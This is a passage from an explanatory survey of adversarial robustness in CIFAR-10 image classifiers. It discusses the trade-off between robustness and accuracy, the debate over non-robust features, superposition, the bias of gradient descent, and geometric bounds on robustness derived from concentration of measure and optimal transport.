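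Yang and colleagues recommend methods that limit how steeply the outputs change and that carry over well to new images. Limiting the steepness is not enough, because gradient regularization produces nearly the same steepness as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

Dropout is meant to improve performance on new images by switching off random units during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Adding it to TRADES with a weight of 6 reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 points to 26.5. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points. With adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. These figures come from single runs. Without dropout, the networks resisted attacks on more than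 90% of their training images, which suggests robust overfitting. Early stopping might therefore have achieved some of the same gain. Still, both accuracies can rise together when a network overfits less.

### A conflict caused by too few examples

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robustness and accuracy can conflict even when a perfect classifier exists and every altered example has the correct label. The paper analyses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs.

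In a version of their example, the inputs are three numbers and the correct output always equals the first, so the right weights are (1, 0, 0). The learner sees one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 0. Many weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 0). It then gets a second example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0). The weights on the first two inputs correctly add up to 1, but the learner has split that total equally between them when all of it should go to the first.

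Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs the learner sees later. Suppose the three inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The original weights ignore the first input and have an average squared error of 1. The new weights are off by ½ on each of the first two inputs, so their error is ¼·1 + ¼·10 = 2.75. The extra example made the predictions worse even though its label was correct, because the examples didn't determine all the weights and the preference for small weights led to the wrong values. With enough varied examples, the learner would find the right weights.

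Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, in this case attacked images. A neural network has far more parameters than it needs to fit them, so its behaviour on other images depends on similar inductive biases. The analogy with linear models is loose, because networks are not linear and nobody knows exactly what their inductive biases are.

If this explanation is right, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. Tsipras and colleagues had emphasized the opposite trend in a similar experiment. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as they added more. They concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists with unlimited data, whereas Raghunathan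 and colleagues expect it to disappear.

Later results on CIFAR-10 fit the second forecast better. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised a robust network's clean accuracy by almost 6 points just by adding photographs to the training data, and its robust accuracy rose too. Clean accuracy could still level off below that of an ordinary network.

Robust self-training can also reduce the conflict by using unlabelled images. Developers first train an ordinary network, use it to label the additional images, and then train a robust network on everything. This pulls the robust network's predictions towards those of the ordinary network on a wide range of inputs. In the regression example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second input varies much more than the first, so a mistake in its weight adds more to the error. The method then selects the weights that fit both training examples and keep predictions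 on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the original ones. These weights are 10/11 for the first input and 1/11 for the second, and the error falls to about 0.09.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is the lowest possible. On CIFAR-10, with the unlabelled photographs that Carmon and colleagues had used, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. The gains were largest for the smallest sets, where adversarial training had reduced clean accuracy the most.

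### Does robustness need a more complex classifier?

Preetum Nakkiran suggested in 2019 that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. A simple classifier could then be accurate or robust but not both, even with unlimited data, while a sufficiently complex one could be both.

Mądry and colleagues' results somewhat support this. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrower of their two networks, but by only 7.9 points in the wider one.

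Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are complex enough to fit even randomly labelled images. Networks can also fit images robustly. The one that Yang and colleagues trained on the test set fitted all 10,000 images almost perfectly under attack. But these networks may have memorized their images, and a robust rule that also works on new images could require more capacity than memorizing does. Nakkiran's suggestion is therefore still a plausible explanation for why larger networks do better, but it doesn't imply that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is permanent.

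### Does the definition of robustness create the conflict?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the conflict comes partly from how researchers define robustness, and that a better definition could reconcile it with accuracy. The TRADES penalty illustrates how a definition could create this conflict, because the penalty is zero only if the predicted probabilities stay the same throughout the permitted region. Suppose an attack makes a picture of a frog slightly ambiguous, so that the correct probability of "frog" falls from 90% to 80%, with "cat" as the only alternative. If a network outputs the correct probabilities for both versions, the divergence between its two predictions is 0.037. With a weight of 6, the penalty is 0.22, even though the network classifies both versions as "frog". Training therefore pushes the network to output incorrect probabilities for at least one version.

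*Robust Alignment*, the 2026 paper that found attacks on borderline training images to be nearly useless, develops a related idea. Wang and colleagues argue that the label should stay the same under attack, but that the network's internal signals should be free to change. They blame the conflict on a mismatch between images and internal signals: adversarial training forces a network to treat different versions of a picture as identical, which produces a needlessly complicated decision boundary. Their ideal, which they do not expect networks to meet exactly, is

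h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ·(h(x + Δ) − h(x))

Here h(x) is the signals in any layer of the network, Δ is the attacker's change to the image, and μ runs from 0 to 1. When the image is halfway to its attacked version, the signals should also be halfway between their original and attacked values.

To approach this ideal, developers weaken the attack on borderline images and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty uses two randomly altered copies of the same image, such as different crops. They attack both copies and blend the results, for instance 30% of one and 70% of the other. The penalty is meant to make the network's prediction on this blend match a 30:70 blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies.

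The table compares the basic version of this method with PGD training and TRADES. Each figure is an average of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
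| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Robust Alignment | 87.54% | 51.76% |

The method slightly improves on PGD training in both clean and robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 93.02%, according to VanillaBench. PGD training lowers that by 10.1 points, and the new method recovers 0.8 of them. On the wider network, it recovers 0.05 of about 8.5 points, which is less than the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues added their method to a stronger existing one, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. They call the mismatch a key reason for the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, but if it is, their method removes only a small part of the mismatch.

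### What belongs to the data and what to the method

A single network can classify practically all of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly both with and without an attack at 8/255, so the images themselves don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. The tradeoff arises when a network has to learn from a limited number of images and then classify new ones. Most of the loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the training methods and the amount of data they need. More images and larger networks have reduced this loss from about 8 percentage points to about 2. It is unclear whether more data would eliminate the rest, or whether some of the patterns that make ordinary networks accurate are fragile in all pictures of these classes.

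A conflict of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues describe would not explain the much larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. If p were 0.95, Tsipras and colleagues' theorem would allow a network with that clean accuracy to be perfectly robust. For the theorem to limit its robust accuracy to 73.71%, p would have to be about 0.921. A classifier that used only the strong feature would then have 92.1% accuracy with or without an attack, so developers could gain 18 points of robust accuracy by giving up 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

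No known method achieves such an exchange on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 1 to 5, their network lost almost as much clean accuracy as it gained in robust accuracy. If CIFAR-10 has features that are 92% accurate and withstand every permitted attack, neither adversarial training nor TRADES has isolated them.

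## Do classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

Ordinary networks classify CIFAR-10 images accurately but have no robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this is because much of the accuracy comes from patterns that people don't notice. These patterns help predict the class of new images, but a small change to an image can reverse them. If this is right, adversarial examples are not simply mistakes in a network, and making a network robust means giving up information that helps it classify.

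### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some positive ρ. It then tends to have the same sign as the label.
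- It is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ, for some positive γ, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on unaltered images but an attacker can make the average negative.

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, in which accuracy and robustness conflict, contains both robust and fragile features. Its strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which an attack lowers only to 0.79. The average of its 3,072 weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack lowers this to −0.95. Ordinary training optimises only for usefulness on unaltered images, so it favours the fragile average.

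### Images rebuilt from a robust network

To test whether real images contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust ones from the CIFAR-10 training set. They started with a network that had been through adversarial training and treated the signals in its last hidden layer as its features. For each training image, such as a picture of a frog, they then did the following:

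1. Pick another training image at random, such as a truck.
2. Change the truck's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, with no limit on the total change, until the robust network's signals closely match those for the frog.
3. Add the result to a new training set with the label "frog".

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the truck image. Because that image was chosen at random, such patterns no longer help predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another training set in the same way from an ordinary network's signals. They trained new networks on each set without attacks and tested them on the original test images. The attack budgets in the table are measured in ℓ2 distance, and 0.5 is the usual one.

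| Training images | Training | Clean | Robust, budget 0.25 | Robust, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network, so the data affect robustness. But at the usual perturbation budget, the new network has less than a third of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one, so the rebuilt images preserve only part of what made that network robust.

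### Images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter every training image, changing it by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled the image with that class. They chose the class at random in one version of the training set. In the other they used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". To a person, almost every image in the new training set has the wrong label.

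A new network trained on the randomly relabelled images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, and one trained with the fixed relabelling classified 43.7% correctly.

The fixed relabelling is the stronger test because it consistently pairs what people can see with the wrong label. Images that look like dogs, for example, are labelled "frog". The trained network still gave the real label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%. If it had learned the visible pattern, it would have labelled the dogs in the test set "frog" and got almost every test image wrong. Only the attacker's small change connected the training images labelled "frog" with real frogs, so the change must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of frogs.

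When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with a robust network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the real label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small changes rarely alter a robust network's prediction, so these images contained few useful patterns from the target class.

The random relabelling is less conclusive because a network can also learn from robust features in those images. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Under random labels the feature predicts nothing at first, but the attack shifts it slightly towards whichever label the image receives, which creates a faint correlation that the network can learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the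 randomly relabelled images, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, with the fixed relabelling. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed version.

These patterns could also explain why images that fool one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the images with the fixed relabelling. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images. We would expect this if different networks learn similar fragile patterns from the same data.

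### What adversarial training discards

Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on any pattern that the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues show how this works in a problem with two Gaussian classes, where every input value has mean m for the positive class, −m for the negative class, and variance v for both. The most accurate classifier gives each value a weight of m/v. Training against a small ℓ2 attack leaves the means as they are but, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, replaces each variance by

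v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. Take one value with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are equally good at telling the classes apart, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But an attacker who moves each value by 0.1 removes a tenth of the first signal and all of the second. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so each contributes half of the average score. If λ is 10, robust training gives them weights of 0.84 and 0.73, and the fragile value's contribution falls to about 8%.

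The robust classifier therefore has less information to use. Ilyas and colleagues infer that it should need more training examples, and they regard Schmidt and colleagues' theorem on sample sizes as a natural consequence. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where additional images greatly raise robust accuracy. However, the argument does not establish how much robust accuracy the remaining patterns allow. People recognize most attacked images, so the robust patterns must contain most of the necessary information, but 50,000 photographs may be too few for a network to learn those patterns.

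### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

The online journal Distill published several responses to the paper. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns at all. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting parameters. Each step of his attack lowers

L(attacked network, x, target class) + average of L(other network, x, correct class)

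The attack therefore looks for a change that fools one network while the other ten still give the right answer. This avoids patterns that really predict "frog", because adding one should push all the networks towards "frog". At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

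Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the fixed relabelling:

| Attack used to alter the training images | Real label on test images | Shifted label on test images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on his images learned the visible pattern and classified dogs as frogs, so fragile but useful patterns can't explain every adversarial example. In his PGD experiment, which used ℓ∞ attacks, the network followed the visible pattern more often than the hidden one. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with smaller ℓ2 changes, so how much a network relies on hidden patterns seems to depend on the details of the attack.

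Nakkiran also built a dataset that, as far as he could see, contained nothing fragile. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This supports the view that fitting wrong labels can by itself destroy robustness, as Dong and colleagues argue for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

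In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such "bugs" exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because networks would still learn fragile patterns that help them classify. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither fool other networks nor teach them anything, which strengthens the evidence that the two properties are linked.

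Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. He notes that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on altered images. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, including his dataset of black and white squares. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a precise definition still needs future research, and they base their argument on the experiments.

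### Do the patterns help other learning methods?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a truly useful feature should help many learning methods, and doubted that noise-like patterns do. They tested this with ordinary classifiers and three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar signals for two altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion.

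Li and colleagues trained each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, built much as Ilyas and colleagues had built theirs, then trained a linear classifier on the signals each method produced. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images, and used the lowest of the four methods' ratios as the score. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different types of ordinary classifier but poorly between learning methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning.

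This narrows the original claim without refuting it. Adversarial training and TRADES train classifiers with labels, and for such classifiers the hidden patterns predict the labels of new test images. A method that learns to fill in missing parts of a picture may ignore a faint pattern because the pattern doesn't help with that task.

Li, Wang and colleagues also questioned the robust dataset. They used AutoAttack to test ordinary classifiers trained on it, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and one classifier kept only 12.37% accuracy. The models trained without labels did not become usefully robust either. Li, Wang and colleagues inferred that robust features alone are not enough to make a classifier robust, and that something in the model must also cause the weakness.

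### Two kinds of adversarial example

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments with a ResNet-50. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 62.0% accuracy when the relabelling was random and 33.4% when it was fixed, so the basic finding holds.

They also report a fall in robust accuracy from 61.6% to 2.0% at 8/255. These figures belong to two different networks. The network with 61.6% went through adversarial training on the original images, and the one with 2.0% went through ordinary training on the robust dataset. The robust dataset did have some effect, because the same network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, where an ordinary network kept 3.7%. But at 8/255, practically none of the robustness carried over. (The 61.6% itself is probably too high. Crawford and colleagues used PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class,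 which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.)

To explain the difference, they tried to separate adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one network. For each network, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting parameters. They measured how far an attack on the first network changed the average prediction of the other four, then divided this by the typical difference in that average between two unaltered images from the classes involved. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had changed class, while a score near 0 means their predictions barely change. The table shows how many successful attacks scored below 0.1.

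| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained on the robust dataset | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
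| Trained on the robust dataset | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

Bugs are common when the attacker's budget is small. With a larger budget, PGD mostly finds changes that affect all the networks, and adversarial training raises the budget at which this happens. According to Crawford and colleagues, altering the predictive patterns that an ordinary network uses takes an average change of about 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 13 for an adversarially trained network. The 13-level average is above the usual budget of 8, but the amount varies considerably between images, so many remain vulnerable.

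On the adversarially trained network, more than a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 look like bugs, so fragile patterns probably account for only part of the remaining failures. But the line between bugs and fragile patterns is uncertain, because the scores are continuous and the method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn the same patterns.

The two kinds of weakness also seem to need different remedies. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimization, which flattens the loss surface much as adversarial weight perturbation does. This reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the patterns the network relied on were just as fragile. Altering them still took a change of about 3 levels, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.6%.

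Crawford and colleagues had suspected that bugs would explain the failure of the robust dataset, but bugs made up less than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255. The network had again learned fragile patterns. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones. An image that contains the robust feature therefore contains the fragile ones too, and nothing in ordinary training makes a network use the robust feature. On this view, Li, Wang and colleagues are wrong to treat the failure as evidence that robust features are not enough, because the network never relied on them.

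### Features that share dimensions

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. A layer with n signals has n dimensions, and researchers often picture each feature as a direction in that space. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

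On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the interference between them stays small, but an attacker can make it add up by raising many features slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the feature for "frog" by 0.1. Raising all of them by 0.1 activates "frog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the picture has become more like a frog. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same arithmetic for small changes to pixels.

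*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 signals and then reconstruct the features. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, except when features shared a dimension in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was half as large in the robust network.

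The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can measure superposition in them directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's signals from a small number of active features. On ImageNet, these rebuilt the signals of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right that robust networks use fewer patterns, the signals in those networks may contain less to rebuild. The experiment did not include CIFAR-10, and nobody has reduced superposition in a real classifier to see whether that makes it more robust.

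Superposition would explain why robustness requires larger networks, because the same number of dimensions holds fewer features when they overlap less. It less easily explains why a new network can learn from the relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, which the new network can learn from. This explanation requires the interference to be similar in separately trained networks, which their experiments do not test. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) lists as an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it. If they use it, the two accounts may partly describe the same patterns.

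### The bias of gradient descent

The training procedure may also favour fragile solutions when robust ones are available. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks, but only for robustness on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extended the analysis to new examples. It assumes that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and that the network is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a standard classification loss. Under these assumptions, training produces a network that classifies new examples accurately but can be fooled by small changes to them, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

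In a simpler case, there are 100 cluster centres, each of length 1, exactly at right angles to the others, and labelled +1 or −1. A linear classifier can measure how far an input extends towards each centre, multiply that by the centre's label and add up the results. At a positive centre, the score is 1. An attacker can bring it to zero by moving the input 0.01 along each of the 100 directions, away from positive centres and towards negative ones, because each move lowers the score by 0.01. The total change has a length of only 0.1, because the moves are at right angles.

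A network with one ReLU unit per cluster can avoid this. Each unit subtracts 0.5 from its measurement and outputs zero if the result is negative. At the positive centre, the attack lowers the matching unit's output from 0.5 to 0.49, and the other 99 units still output zero. To bring the score to zero, the attacker needs a change of length 0.5, five times the length of this attack. Both classifiers classify every unaltered centre correctly, so ordinary training does not favour the robust one. The linear classifier has the smallest weights that give every centre a score of +1 or −1, and gradient descent tends to produce small weights.

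The same data allow a robust classifier, so the fragility in this example comes from how the classifier combines the directions. This suggests that the training procedure matters more than Ilyas and colleagues' experiments indicate, though they too describe a problem where adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier that ordinary training misses. The theorems cover small networks and ordinary training. They help explain why a standard CIFAR-10 network has no robustness, but adversarial training and TRADES minimize different losses, and nobody has shown that the same bias limits their robustness.

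## Does the geometry of images set a limit on robustness?

If the remaining failures come from the training data or the training procedure, improving these could remove them. But several theorems from 2018 raise the possibility that no improvement in training would be enough. They show that when data are spread out in a certain way over a space with very many dimensions, small changes can fool every classifier, or every classifier that makes any mistakes. Each theorem depends on an assumption about the data, and researchers have since tested how well CIFAR-10 images fit these assumptions.

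### Most points are near an edge

If we remove the outermost 1% of a ball's radius in three dimensions, 97% of the volume remains. But a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In 3,072 dimensions, the fraction that remains is 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, so nearly all of the ball's volume is in that outer layer.

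Boundaries that cut through a space behave the same way. The equator divides the surface of a ball of radius 1 in half. In three dimensions, 10% of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator, but in 3,072 dimensions, all but about 3 parts in 100 million does. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each of the 3,072 coordinates is typically only about 0.018 in size. No other boundary that divides the surface in half has fewer points within a given distance of it than the equator does. Mathematicians call this crowding of points near a boundary concentration of measure, and they call results about which shape minimizes it isoperimetric inequalities.

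Now suppose the region is the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, and that it covers 1% of the surface. These errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. On a globe, the cap starts at a height of 0.98, and most of the surface is far from it. In 3,072 dimensions, it starts at a height of 0.042. A typical point is then only about 0.04 from an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

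### What the theorems prove

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a classifier that has to tell two such spheres apart, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. They proved that if its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). Any fixed error rate therefore leaves errors very close to most points when n is large.

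*Adversarial Spheres* trained a ReLU network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The paper also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. This network makes no errors anywhere if all 500 of its coefficients lie in a known range, so its robustness can be checked exactly. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients were in that range, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 coefficients were wrong, but the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random points. The errors in the coefficients cancel out on a random point, but an attacker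 can move the point in the direction of the worst one.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes, and it assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) removes the sphere. It proves the same kind of result for any concentrated space, which Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, restate as

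robust error ≥ h(ordinary error, ε)

Here h(α, ε) is the smallest share of the data that can lie within ε of a region containing at least a share α of the data. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives an example with random strings of n bits, where an attacker can raise the error from 1% to 50% by changing on the order of √n bits. If n is 3,072 and the classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with the most ones, changing about 65 bits, or 2% of the string, is enough.

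Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not need the classifier to make mistakes. They assume instead that no class is too tightly packed. Scale all the values in an image to run from 0 to 1, so that every image is a point in a cube, and let U be the highest probability density of a class, where 1 means that the class covers the cube evenly. Then choose a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of the cube. For ℓ2 attacks, the share of that class that the classifier gets wrong, with or without a change of size ε, is at least

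1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

With U = 1 and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the formula gives 93%. But photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, since almost every point in it looks like coloured static. Suppose a class filled 2^-3072 of the cube, the share it would fill if each of the 3,072 values were limited to half its range. U would then be at least 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is 36 times the budget.

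For ℓ∞ attacks the formula is the same, and at 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues derive a sharper version for classes that take up little of the cube. If the classifier assigns a class's label to a tenth of the cube and the class covers the cube evenly, at least 91.3% of the class fails at 8/255, but 90% would fail without any attack because only a tenth of the cube gets the right label. They conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

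*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a smooth generative model, which turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. Gaussian space is concentrated too. If a region has half of the probability, at least 97.7% of lists lie within 2 units of it, however many numbers they contain. A list of 100 numbers is typically about 10 units from the origin, so 2 units is a modest distance. Because the model is smooth, moving 2 units changes the picture only a little, and most pictures are therefore close to one that the classifier labels differently. The result limits the robustness of every classifier, but only on pictures from that model, and photographs may be distributed differently.

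### How concentrated is CIFAR-10?

Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated h from the images. They looked for a region that contains at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images and has as few others as possible within the attacker's reach. They grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. At 8/255, the best region they found held 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% were in it or within reach of it. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with 18.13% robust error. When they repeated the search with an error rate close to that of Mądry and colleagues' network, the robust error came to 29.21%, while the network's measured robust error was 52.96%.

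These figures could be far above the true value of h, because the search considered only one kind of region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, instead used half-spaces, each containing all the images on one side of a flat boundary. On artificial Gaussian data, where the true value can be calculated as 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. The table shows how much each kind of region grows on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can move images into it.

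| Budget | Outside the boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of pictures, which form a half-space. If an attacker can brighten any picture by 8 levels, the only additional failures are pictures that were already within 8 levels of the cutoff. There are few of them because overall brightness varies much more than that between photographs, so the half-space grows little. Prescott and colleagues searched for directions like this one, in which the images vary a lot compared with what the attacker can change.

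At the usual budget, concentration therefore makes at most about one point of additional error under attack unavoidable for a classifier with about 5% ordinary error. The leading RobustBench network of April 2026 loses 20 points of accuracy under attack. The implied limit on robust accuracy, 93.7% or higher, is also above the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws.

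This does not mean that anyone can train such a classifier. Prescott and colleagues define it as giving the right label everywhere outside the chosen region, which requires already knowing the right labels. Real classifiers also make their mistakes on confusing pictures, such as cats that look like dogs, rather than on a chosen set of bright ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimates of the limit must account for the labels, which could lower the limit. But the paper agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability.

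### Pairing up images from two classes

Overlap between the classes could also limit robustness. If an attacker can turn a cat and a horse into the same picture, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used this fact to derive a lower bound on the error under attack of every classifier, including one that makes no mistakes on unaltered images.

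They compare each image in one class with each image in the other and mark the pairs that differ by no more than twice the budget, since the attacker can make those identical. An algorithm then matches as many marked pairs as possible, using each image only once. If C is the share of images left unmatched, the lowest possible robust error on those images is

(1 − C)/2

If there are 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses and the algorithm matches 200 pairs, every classifier fails on at least 200 of the 4,000 images, or 5%, which is what the formula gives for C = 0.9. The name "optimal transport" comes from the general theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, the cost of moving a cat onto a horse is 0 if the attacker can make the two identical and 1 otherwise.

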